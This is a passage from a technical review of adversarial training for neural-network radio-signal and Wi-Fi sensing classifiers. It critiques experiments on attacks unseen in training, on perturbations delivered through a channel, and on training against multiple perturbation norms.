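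Judging that conclusion requires the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD, and the margins that Liu and colleagues report give an upper bound on it. Their own defence, a network that denoises the signal before classification, was more accurate than adversarial training by at least 20.58% in relative terms at every PGD strength. The denoiser's accuracy was 39.83% at a limit of 0.150, so the adversarially trained network's accuracy was at most $39.83/1.2058 = 33.0\%$. The same calculation gives an upper bound for each of the other attacks.

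| Test attack | Ceiling at weakest setting | Ceiling at strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limits 0.1 to 0.2 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| BIM, limits 0.1 to 0.2 | 33.1 | 29.1 |
| MIM, limits 0.1 to 0.2 | 33.2 | 21.9 |
| AutoAttack, limits 0.1 to 0.2 | 32.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepFool, 1 to 5 steps | 47.3 | 30.2 (reported) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 to 9 iterations | 49.0 | 32.1 (reported) |
| NES, strengths 5 to 25 | 51.2 | 33.2 |

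The training limit of 0.16 lies between two of the test limits, 0.150 and 0.175, at which the network's accuracy under PGD was at most 33.0% and 32.2%. Its accuracy was therefore at most three points lower under DeepFool than under PGD, and at most about one point lower under Carlini-Wagner. There may have been no drop at all, because the PGD figures are upper bounds. The same arithmetic gives a clean accuracy of 63.5%, which PGD, the attack used in training, reduced by about half.

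The experiment gives much better evidence for the strength of the rival defence, a denoiser, than for a failure of adversarial training on unseen attacks. The denoiser had 60.12% accuracy against five steps of DeepFool, twice that of the adversarially trained network. The gap is wider than under PGD because the denoiser does better, not because adversarial training does much worse. Adversarial training is most likely to have suffered a real drop under MIM at a limit of 0.2, where its accuracy was at most 21.9%, compared with at most 30.8% under PGD at the same limit, but these upper bounds don't show the actual difference in accuracy.

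The attack strengths are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues set PGD, BIM, MIM and AutoAttack by perturbation size, but DeepFool by number of steps and Carlini-Wagner by number of iterations, and they do not report the power of the perturbations those last two produced. Nine iterations is very few for a Carlini-Wagner search, and with longer runs both attacks would probably have brought accuracy close to zero, as they did for retrained image networks. The figures of 30.16% and 32.12% therefore depend on how long the attacks ran. A fair comparison would cap every attack at the same SPR, or run the Carlini-Wagner loss inside the $\ell_\infty$ limit, as Mądry and colleagues did for images.

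The training attack may have been too strong. The paper gives a perturbation limit of 0.16 but not the signal power. If the average power per sample is 1, a perturbation that changes every I and Q value by 0.16 has an SPR of 12.9 dB and about five times the power of the standard *SafeAMC* attack. That is more power than an attacker needs to turn 16QAM into 64QAM, so low accuracy under PGD would be partly unavoidable.

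### Perturbations from other networks

In *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues changed both the attack algorithm and the source model between training and testing. They used RML2016.10b, a sister dataset of RML2016.10a with ten modulations, at an SNR of 10 dB. They added PGD examples to a ResNet's training set, then attacked the ResNet with FGSM, MIM and DIM, a variant of MIM with an adaptive step size. They computed every attack perturbation on a group of three other networks.

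Adversarial training improved accuracy against all three. This result is in tension with the paper's introduction, which describes adversarial training as hard to adapt to new and more aggressive attacks. The test was lenient because the perturbations came from other networks. Even so, DIM at a limit of 0.0015 (about 16.5 dB SPR by the paper's formula) cut the undefended network's accuracy by 65%.

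Adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on unattacked signals here too. Zhang and colleagues tested only on signals that the original ResNet had classified correctly, and their adversarially trained network got 81.61% of these right with no attack. Their own defence detects suspicious signals, passes them through a generative network and sends them to a separate classifier. It classified 99.63% correctly with no attack, and was also 10.78% more accurate than adversarial training against DIM at the same limit.

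*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a small transformer that learns its robustness from another network. The attack perturbations came from a substitute model. When they were 10 dB weaker than the noise, the robust transformer was 14.0% more accurate than an ordinarily trained one under PGD and 9.5% more accurate under the fast gradient method (FGM), the one-step attack with an $\ell_2$ limit. At 20 dB weaker, the advantages shrank to 3% and 2.3%, because such weak attacks do little damage.

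### A contrary result with an unseen norm

Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, conclude that adversarial training on a mixture of two attacks also gives robustness to three unseen ones. They trained VT-CNN2 on FGSM and PGD examples from RML2016.10a, both under $\ell_\infty$ limits, and tested it at an SNR of 10 dB on those two attacks and on FGM, DeepFool and a universal perturbation. They also trained a version that had first learnt to imitate a larger network, and a third in which they then removed most of the weights in the largest layer.

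The most informative comparison concerns FGM, because it includes a network trained on that attack alone. The network trained on FGSM and PGD was considerably more accurate under FGM than this one. Taken at face value, $\ell_\infty$ training prepared the network for an $\ell_2$ attack better than $\ell_2$ training did. That would fit the expectation that the choice of norm matters less for signals of 256 numbers than for photographs.

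The specialist may have done poorly because its training was weak, which would make it easy to beat. Baishya and Manoj describe adding adversarial examples to the clean training data, and the retraining experiments on images showed that a fixed set of one-step examples is a weak form of training. FGM is also a mild $\ell_2$ attack. It takes one step and spreads its energy in proportion to the gradient, so it does not search for the few samples where a concentrated change would do most harm. An $\ell_2$ version of PGD would better test whether the robustness extends to the new threat set.

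Baishya and Manoj compare their three adversarially trained networks under DeepFool and the universal perturbation only with one another, not with an undefended network, so the results do not show how much protection the training added. The comparison does show that the starting network matters. After the same adversarial training, the two compressed networks were about 20% more accurate under PGD than the standard one when the perturbation was as strong as the noise (10 dB SPR). The network that had learnt from a larger one also lost the least accuracy on clean signals, falling from 77.97% to 75.61%, while the standard one fell from 73.31% to 66.98%.

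### The closest equivalent of a cross-attack table

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, used the design closest to that of the image experiments. They trained three versions of VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB, each on perturbations from a different source: FGM, an existing perturbation generator called PGM, and a new generator they designed. The new generator turns random numbers into perturbations meant to still work after passing through a fading channel, when the attacker knows the channel's statistics but not its current state. It is also trained to make the received perturbations resemble both Gaussian noise and FGM perturbations.

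Protection transferred better in one direction than the other, as it did for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ training on images. Training on FGM or PGM gave little protection against the new generator, but training on the new generator's perturbations protected the network against that generator and against channel-adjusted versions of FGM and PGM.

The first half of this result is surprising because Sinha and Soysal limit the new generator's power in the $\ell_2$ norm, the same norm that FGM uses. The generator produces perturbations without seeing the signal, and their strength is measured at the receiver, after the channel. A network that resisted the whole $\ell_2$ set would also resist the generator within the same limit, so FGM training evidently did not produce such a network. Stale examples are a likely cause, because Sinha and Soysal describe adding perturbed signals to the dataset and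 retraining. If they trained at a lower perturbation strength than they tested, that would be another likely cause.

The third network's success is less remarkable. The defender's generator had a different architecture from the attacker's, but both used the same training method and channel statistics, so the attacker's perturbations were hardly unseen. The FGM and PGM attacks were new to this network, but the versions tested also used perturbations that do not depend on the signal. Networks can learn to resist such perturbations fairly easily, and on CIFAR-10 simple retraining was enough to stop most of them. Sinha and Soysal did not test their network on an attack that adapts to each signal, so it is uncertain how many other kinds of attack it can resist.

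## Tests with radio channels, generated perturbations and measured signals

In most of the simulations described so far, the perturbation reached the classifier exactly as the attacker had computed it, apart from some Gaussian noise that Maroto and colleagues added in one test. A perturbation sent from a separate transmitter passes through its own radio channel and arrives with an unknown phase and delay, and the attacker often has to choose it before knowing the signal. These conditions weaken the attack, so an experimenter can easily credit the defence when the attack actually failed because the perturbation was badly delivered.

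### What a channel does to a perturbation

If each pair of samples is written as a complex number $I+jQ$, the receiver gets

$$r = h_t x + h_a \delta + n,$$

where $h_t$ describes the channel from the transmitter, $h_a$ describes the channel from the attacker, and $n$ is noise. The magnitude of $h_a$ scales the perturbation and its angle $\theta$ rotates it.

Rotating a perturbation can greatly change its effect. Suppose an attacker aligns an $\ell_2$ perturbation with the gradient of the loss. To a linear approximation, rotating it by $\theta$ multiplies the increase in loss by $\cos\theta$. The attack has half its effect at 60° and none at 90°. Beyond 90°, the perturbation lowers the loss and helps the classifier. If the phase is completely random, the average effect is zero.

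Rotation leaves a perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm unchanged but can increase its $\ell_\infty$ norm. An FGSM perturbation that moves I and Q by $\varepsilon$ each can arrive, after a 45° rotation, as a change of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ in I alone. It is then outside the $\ell_\infty$ threat set, although its power is the same. A defender who trains under an $\ell_\infty$ limit would have to raise the limit by 3 dB to cover every rotation.

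Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated a radio channel between an attacker and VT-CNN2, using RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The channel includes path loss, random shadowing by obstacles, and Rayleigh fading, the random variation in strength and phase that occurs when many reflections overlap. Perturbations computed without regard to the channel had almost no effect at low power, while those computed to account for it reduced accuracy substantially.

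The most effective of these attacks, by Kim and colleagues, put the perturbation's power where the channel is strong. It did more damage than dividing the perturbation by the channel coefficients to cancel the channel, which delivers the intended shape but uses most of the available power on the samples that fade the most.

They also found that an attacker who knew the exact channel but not the signal did more damage than one who knew the signal but only the statistics of the channel. When the attacker also had to use a substitute model with one more layer than the target, the attack did about as badly as one that ignored the channel.

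A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another. The two receivers had different channels, but their classifiers were also trained on different data, so the channel may not be the only reason. A perturbation designed jointly for both receivers fooled both.

The simulation may exaggerate how much a channel scrambles a perturbation, because it gives each of the 128 samples its own channel coefficient. If the phases of these coefficients are independent, the samples' contributions largely cancel, and the typical effect on the loss is about $1/\sqrt{2\times128}=1/16$ of the intended one. A real channel normally barely changes during a short signal, so it rotates all the samples by nearly the same angle. The simulation also makes the attack easier in one way, by assuming that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the signal.

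Kim and colleagues used randomised smoothing and did not test adversarial training, because they argued that the receiver would need to know which attack to expect. Their results are still relevant to testing adversarial training, since high accuracy against attacks sent through a simulated channel is evidence for a defence only if the same perturbations, after passing through the channel, defeat an undefended network.

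### One fixed perturbation or many

An attacker who does not know the signal in advance can use a universal perturbation. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* that a single universal perturbation is easy to defend against because the network can learn it. They instead used a generator that produces a new universal perturbation each time, and trained it to vary the perturbations widely and to allow for an unknown phase.

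Geometry makes the argument plausible. Every rotation of a perturbation $\delta$ is a combination of $\delta$ and a copy of it turned by 90°, so all the rotations lie in one plane. That plane covers only two of the 256 dimensions of an RML2016.10a signal, so a network can ignore it and lose little information. But 128 sufficiently different perturbations and their rotations can span all 256 dimensions, and a network that ignored them all would have no information left to classify the signal.

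The generator had little advantage against an undefended modulation classifier, where it did about as much damage as the single perturbation. The difference appeared after adversarial training. The defender in this test knew the design of the attacker's generator but not its weights, and therefore trained a similar generator and added its perturbations to the training data. Bahramali and colleagues report that the attack remained more effective than a single perturbation against a network trained on that perturbation. They plot the accuracies for modulation classification without stating them, but they do give figures for two other systems:

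- In a link whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together, the generator raised the rate of wrongly decoded blocks by four orders of magnitude at 6 dB SPR, despite adversarial training. A single perturbation of similar power was ineffective.
- In a neural receiver for OFDM, the scheme that Wi-Fi and 4G use to spread data over many frequencies, the generator increased the bit error rate ninefold, and the single perturbation had a negligible effect.

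Bahramali and colleagues conclude that the defender cannot feasibly train on so many perturbations. This is true if the defender learns them one by one, but min-max training would cover the generator's whole output if it succeeded. They did not test a network trained with PGD, so their experiment does not show whether PGD training would have worked.

Their best-known figures for modulation classification come from a different defence, perturbation subtraction, in which the receiver estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Accuracy was 0.69 without an attack. With subtraction, it fell to 0.67 under the single perturbation and to 0.23 under the generator's perturbations.

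The accuracy of 0.23 reflects the subtraction defence rather than adversarial training, and it exaggerates the strength of the attack. Without any defence, accuracy under the generator's attack stayed at roughly 0.4 or above, so subtraction lowered it. The receiver subtracted the output of its own generator, which was unrelated to the perturbation that had arrived. Subtracting an unrelated perturbation of equal power doubles the total perturbation power on average. Changing a perturbation's sign is also the same as rotating it by 180°, so if the defender's generator had learnt to work at any phase, its subtracted output was a second attack.

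The 0.67 also depends on a generous assumption. The receiver estimated the single perturbation by averaging over 10,000 pilot signals, whose content it knew in advance. Pilots require a cooperating transmitter, so a spectrum monitor listening to an unknown one will not get any.

### Training on a channel-aware generator

Sinha and Soysal tested their new generator over a fading channel like that of Kim and colleagues. They found that training with FGM and PGM, the latter being the generator of Bahramali and colleagues, gave little protection against it. Without a defence, the new generator needed about 3 dB less received power than channel-adjusted FGM or PGM attacks to bring the classifier to the same accuracy. This is the only number they state for their comparisons, and they show the accuracies after adversarial training as curves.

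The channel may also explain why FGM training failed. Sinha and Soysal computed the FGM training examples without a channel, but the test perturbations had passed through a fading channel. The network therefore faced a new generator and a new channel at once. Training it on FGM perturbations that had passed through the simulated channel would separate the two effects. If that network resisted the generator's perturbations, the missing channel would be the cause of the failure, and any defender could correct this without building a generator.

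Sinha and Soysal's successful defence is also hard to reconcile with the result of Bahramali and colleagues, whose attack survived adversarial training. Both groups used the same classifier and dataset, and in both experiments the defender trained a generator without knowing the weights of the attacker's. A difference in how the generators were trained could explain the conflicting results. Bahramali and colleagues reward theirs for producing perturbations that are far apart, whereas Sinha and Soysal push theirs towards FGM perturbations. Sinha and Soysal's attacker and defender may therefore have trained generators that produce similar perturbations. Measuring how much the outputs of these two generators overlap would test this explanation.

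### Misaligned perturbations and borrowed networks

An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each signal must also deliver it on time. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested this in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (2024), using VT-CNN2 and networks that take 512 pairs of I/Q samples and distinguish between simulated Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G transmissions.

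Delaying an FGSM perturbation by a single sample weakened it considerably. On RML2016.10a signals, the damage stopped falling at a delay of about ten samples. Beyond that, lower-power perturbations did no more harm than Gaussian noise of the same power, although higher-power ones kept more of their effect. Universal perturbations are less sensitive to timing, since Sadeghi and Larsson's attack still worked after a random time shift. An attacker without precise timing therefore has good reason to prefer them. Universal perturbations are also the kind that adversarial training handles best, provided there is only one.

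Zhang and colleagues also measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker computes the perturbations on a network other than the target. The target here is a recurrent network, which processes the samples in sequence. It correctly identifies about 91% of unattacked protocol signals. The table gives its accuracy under attack, with no defence.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | FGSM, 12.1 dB SPR | DeepFool | SPR of DeepFool |
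|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 12.8% | 8.1% | 12.1 dB |
| Same design, different random start | 19.7% | 38.4% | 11.2 dB |
| Same layers, different layer sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% | 11.4 dB |
| Fewer layers | 35.6% | 58.0% | 10.2 dB |
| A convolutional network | 48.4% | 77.0% | 20.0 dB |

DeepFool does more damage than FGSM when the attacker has access to the target network, and less otherwise. This is because its perturbations end just past the decision boundary of the attacker's own network, and the target's boundary lies elsewhere. Retraining also moves the boundary, so stored DeepFool perturbations are a poor test of a retrained network.

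### Training for an estimated strength

Zhang and colleagues then retrained VT-CNN2 on a mixture of clean signals and FGSM examples at one strength, $\varepsilon=0.005$. At an SNR of 16 dB, the retraining improved accuracy against attacks with $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.005. When the attack was much weaker than the training examples, the retrained network could do worse than the original.

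By their conversion, $\varepsilon=0.002$ is about 10 dB SPR on these signals, so 0.001 is about 16 dB and 0.005 about 2 dB. In *SafeAMC*, by contrast, the small network gained accuracy against weaker attacks when it trained on stronger ones. This may be because PGD can produce perturbations of any size up to its limit, whereas a fixed FGSM set contains only full-size ones.

Their remedy first uses a recurrent network to estimate the strength of the attack, choosing among $\varepsilon = 0$, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimate was right 72% of the time and within one level 96.75% of the time. At the highest strength, the combined system reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 10% for the original network. On clean signals it lost some accuracy, mainly at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

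These gains look too good, because a perturbation at 2 dB SPR is strong enough to turn QPSK into BPSK. Such a perturbation has nearly two thirds of the signal's power. Turning a QPSK symbol into a BPSK symbol means moving the point $(0.707,\,0.707)$ to $(1,\,0)$, which takes a power of $0.293^2+0.707^2\approx0.586$, or 2.3 dB SPR. No classifier could reliably tell the two modulations apart under the worst perturbation at 2 dB, so an accuracy of 60% suggests that the test perturbations were far from the worst.

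As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker steals the original network's weights before the defender uses that same network to produce training examples and retrains. The attacker's "perfect knowledge" is therefore of a network no longer in use. Thakur and colleagues' retrained image networks also resisted stored examples but not fresh ones. The two-step system was also tested only at the strengths used in training.

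The same study tests a network on an attack it had not trained on and compares it with one that had, which is rare in the radio literature. The accuracies below are for DeepFool attacks on RML2016.10a signals at high SNR. The third figure assumes that the 8% improvement the paper reports is in percentage points.

| VT-CNN2 system | Accuracy under DeepFool |
|---|---|
| Original network | 17.3% |
| Undefended, attacker's copy had a different random start | 43.7% |
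| Two-step system trained on FGSM | about 25% |
| Two-step system trained on DeepFool | 57% |

The system trained on FGSM scores about 32 points lower than the one trained on DeepFool. This looks like a large failure to generalise, though part of the gap may come from the two-step design rather than from adversarial training. The estimator was also trained only on FGSM, so it may have failed to recognise DeepFool perturbations and sent them to the wrong classifier. Perturbation strength is not an obvious cause, since the DeepFool perturbations averaged 15.7 dB SPR, close to the weakest FGSM examples in training.

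The second row of the table is a reason for caution about all of these figures. An undefended network that differed from the attacker's copy only in its random initialisation had higher accuracy than the network trained with FGSM. Running a new DeepFool attack on each retrained system, with a cap on the attack's power, would show how much of the 57% comes from robustness and how much comes from the retrained network being different from the old one.

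### Measured Wi-Fi signals

All the signals in those experiments were simulated. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) used measured signals for a different task. A Wi-Fi receiver continually estimates how the channel changes the amplitude and phase of each frequency it uses. People alter these estimates as they move, so a neural network can use them to recognise what someone is doing or who they are.

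The experiments used two collections of recordings, NTU-Fi from a laboratory and CSI-Bench from commercial devices in homes and offices. Five kinds of network were adversarially trained on each collection with a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, under an $\ell_2$ limit of 20 dB SPR. They were then attacked at 10 dB SPR, which allows perturbations with ten times the power. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the five networks.

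| Recordings and task | No attack | Attack at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, activity | 95.2 ± 4.8 | 36.3 ± 41.0 |
| Laboratory, identity | 95.8 ± 3.6 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |
| Homes and offices, activity | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 12.6 |
| Homes and offices, identity | 97.6 ± 5.0 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that the success of adversarial training depends on the task, and that identification is inherently easier to defend than activity recognition. However, their attacks on activity recognition succeeded if they caused any wrong answer, while their attacks on identification had to make the network output a particular wrong identity, which is harder.

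The figures show that the two measures are not comparable. An attacker whose goal is any error can leave a signal unchanged, so accuracy under that attack cannot exceed accuracy without one. Yet on the laboratory recordings, the figure reported for identity under attack is four points higher than the accuracy without an attack. The 99.9% is probably the share of attacks that failed to produce the identity the attacker chose, including cases in which the network was wrong anyway.

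Identification also needed little defence. At 10 dB, white-box attacks on the undefended identification networks succeeded 11.4% of the time on the laboratory recordings and 1.4% on the others, compared with about 59% for activity on both sets of recordings. These averages include weaker attacks, described below, so they are not a valid baseline for the activity figures in the table.

The activity results are a better test of generalisation to a stronger attack, and they show low accuracy. But the study does not give the accuracy of the trained networks at 20 dB, or of networks trained at 10 dB. The low accuracy could therefore mean that robustness did not extend to stronger perturbations, that the training had not worked at 20 dB either, or that no network can resist a 10 dB attack on this task. On the laboratory recordings, the results varied widely between the five designs, with a standard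 deviation of 41 points, so the average is a poor guide to any single design.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also limited some attacks to perturbations that a real channel could plausibly produce, which vary smoothly over time and frequency and are correlated between antennas. Averaged over all attack strengths, this limit lowered the success rate against undefended activity networks from 53.5% to 27.1% on the laboratory recordings and from 75.4% to 19.3% on the others. An unconstrained attack is a useful worst case, but it can greatly overstate what an attacker could do by radio. Training only against unconstrained perturbations may also give up clean accuracy to resist signals that no transmitter could deliver.

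### How little of the evidence was gathered over the air

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used real Wi-Fi recordings but added the perturbations in software, after the receiver had processed the signals. They did this because a receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation have no usable gradients, which makes the worst transmitted perturbation intractable to compute. Bahramali and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation rests mainly on simulations and leave tests on real wireless systems to future work. None of the adversarial training results in this section come from transmitted perturbations.

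*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Kim and colleagues, also reports simulated results, despite its title. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded ten commercial transmitters to attack networks that recognise individual devices by their hardware flaws. A universal perturbation computed with almost no knowledge of the target caused errors on 81.7% of packets, but it was again added to the recordings in software.

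There is some hardware evidence that the attacks work. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFA, a radio attack designed to cope with channel effects and with the lack of synchronisation between attacker and victim. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on modulation classifiers across a physical channel, using software-defined radios. The perturbations depend on the modulation but not on the individual signal or its timing, and the paper shows that a device other than the transmitter can send them. So the obstacles that made the simplest attacks fail in Kim and colleagues' simulations do not protect a classifier in practice.

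Sandler and colleagues transmitted one fixed perturbation per modulation. This small set is close to the single universal perturbation that networks learnt to resist in simulation, so adversarial training may do well against it, at least until the attacker computes new perturbations for the retrained network. The same radios could test the retrained network against both the original and the new perturbations.

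## Trials of training on many attacks

An obvious remedy for a network that fails against unseen attacks is to train it on more kinds of attack. Image researchers have worked on this since 2019. Radio researchers have more recently tried meta-learning, which trains a network on many attacks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Suppose the defender knows $n$ attacks with threat sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, each with its own size limit. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training objectives for this case. One averages the loss over the attacks:

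$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The other counts only the most damaging attack on each input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) explains that averaging over the attacks prepares the network for an attacker who picks one at random, while the worst-case objective prepares it for an attacker who picks the best attack for each input. The usual score against the second attacker is union accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every attack. Some papers use "union" differently. In *Generalist++* (2025), it means the average of the accuracies under an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ attack, which is never lower than the true union accuracy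 and is usually higher.

Both objectives require the trainer to run every attack on every input, so the cost grows in proportion to $n$. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, point out another weakness. Each attack searches only its own threat set and makes no use of the others. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation and chooses between the norms at every step:

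1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation $\delta^t$.
2. For each norm $p$, take the steepest step $v_p$ for that norm and project the result into that norm's threat set. The $\ell_1$ step changes only the few numbers with the largest gradients.
3. Compute the loss for each of these candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y).$$

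The final perturbation lies in one of the threat sets, but the search may pass through several. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used 50 steps, which required 50 gradient computations plus extra forward passes to compare the candidates. Running the three attacks separately took 140 gradient computations.

They tested six small ResNets with about 15 attacks, most of them restarted ten times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

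| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

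All three combined methods beat every single-norm network on union accuracy. Multi steepest descent comes within three percentage points of the $\ell_\infty$ specialist on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and does slightly better than the $\ell_2$ specialist on $\ell_2$ attacks. The $\ell_1$ specialist is not a useful benchmark because its training failed. It was 69.1% accurate under $\ell_1$ PGD but only 8.4% under a gradient-free attack within the same limit.

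On CIFAR-10, averaging beat worst-case training by almost six points of union accuracy, although in principle it should not, because worst-case training minimises the loss that an attacker with free choice would cause. On MNIST, worst-case training did better, with 42.1% against 34.9% for averaging, and multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. The separate attacks evidently searched too poorly for the choice of objective to matter much. Training on them was also hard to tune. In the MNIST trials, worst-case training exceeded 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% with about 40% of them.

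Union accuracy also depends on how thorough the evaluation is. The same MNIST network scored 65.2% in an evaluation modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's and 58.4% in the fuller one with restarts.

### Multiple norms under one power limit

For radio signals, much of this problem disappears if every attacker has the same power limit, because the $\ell_2$ threat set then contains the others. Adding $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training could then help only by finding harmful perturbations that the $\ell_2$ attack misses. The CIFAR-10 limits above don't have this property, since a perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 can have an $\ell_2$ norm more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

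Maini and colleagues also left one norm out. They trained an MNIST network on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested it on $\ell_2$ PGD, and its accuracy was only 2% below that of a network trained on all three. That looks like generalisation to an unseen attack, but these limits make the $\ell_2$ attack nearly redundant. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker with limit 0.3 reduces the margin by $A=0.3\|w\|_1$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker with limit 10 reduces it by $B=10\|w\|_\infty$. Since $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, the $\ell_2$ attacker with limit 2 reduces it by

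$$2\|w\|_2\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{A}{0.3}\cdot\frac{B}{10}}\ \approx\ 1.15\sqrt{AB}.$$

The unseen attack is thus at most 15% stronger than the stronger of the two seen attacks. Deep networks are nonlinear but often close to linear near the data. Maini and colleagues say they have no principled reason to expect such robustness in general.

### The remaining gap

Training on several attacks usually gives less robustness to each than training on that attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network on only $\ell_\infty$ attacks and another on only $\ell_1$ attacks, and these reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against the attacks they were trained on. A single network could at best reach 66.2% under both, and the one they trained with worst-case training reached 61.1%. That network had 100% accuracy on its adversarial training examples. They suggest that it memorised these examples because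 it could not learn features that resist both attacks. This would fit their theorem about conflicting features, but a shortage of training data would also produce such a gap between training and test accuracy.

An attacker can also blend the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh combined a scaled-down $\ell_\infty$ perturbation with a scaled-down rotation and shift of the image. The network trained on both had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them and 56.0% under the blend. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Blending $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ perturbations lowered accuracy by only three points, as expected from their analysis of nearly linear networks. In radio, an operator who wants to hide a transmitter's modulation controls its timing and frequency as well as the perturbation, so they could try similar blends.

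### Sampling attacks to save time

Multi steepest descent was still a respectable baseline in 2026. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks, raised union accuracy from the baseline's 15.2% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.8% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing multi-norm method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of limits.

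Other work tries to reduce the computation needed. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch, so a training step takes no more computation than with a single attack. But a run of identical draws can move the weights away from a region that resists the other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this by fine-tuning an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time, for three epochs each, and measuring how its accuracy changed under all the attacks. The changes added up to a net loss of accuracy. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most image distortions, but training on most distortions weakened the network against norm-limited attacks.

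Their explanation is a bound on the average loss $R$ over two attacks when the trainer fine-tunes on the second and changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta R\ \lesssim\ -\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the gradients of the average loss and the second attack's loss, and $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The right side is negative if $\|\Delta\theta\|<2\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi/\lambda$, so a small enough parameter change lowers the average loss, but a larger one can raise it. If the gradients are more than 90° apart, the bound does not guarantee a decrease, however small the change.

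Wang and colleagues respond by switching between 21 attacks at almost every training step. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while still playing. An attack gets a higher score if its own loss has recently been falling, if the losses of the other attacks fell while it was in use, or if training has seldom used it. The trainer then draws the next attack at random, favouring those with high scores. Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness than with simpler sampling schemes, using little computation.

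### Adding new attacks over time

These methods assume that the defender knows all the attacks at the start. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where new attacks appear after deployment and the defender has to respond quickly without retraining from scratch. Dai and colleagues began with a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, then introduced spatial distortion, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and recolouring in turn, fine-tuning for ten epochs each time.

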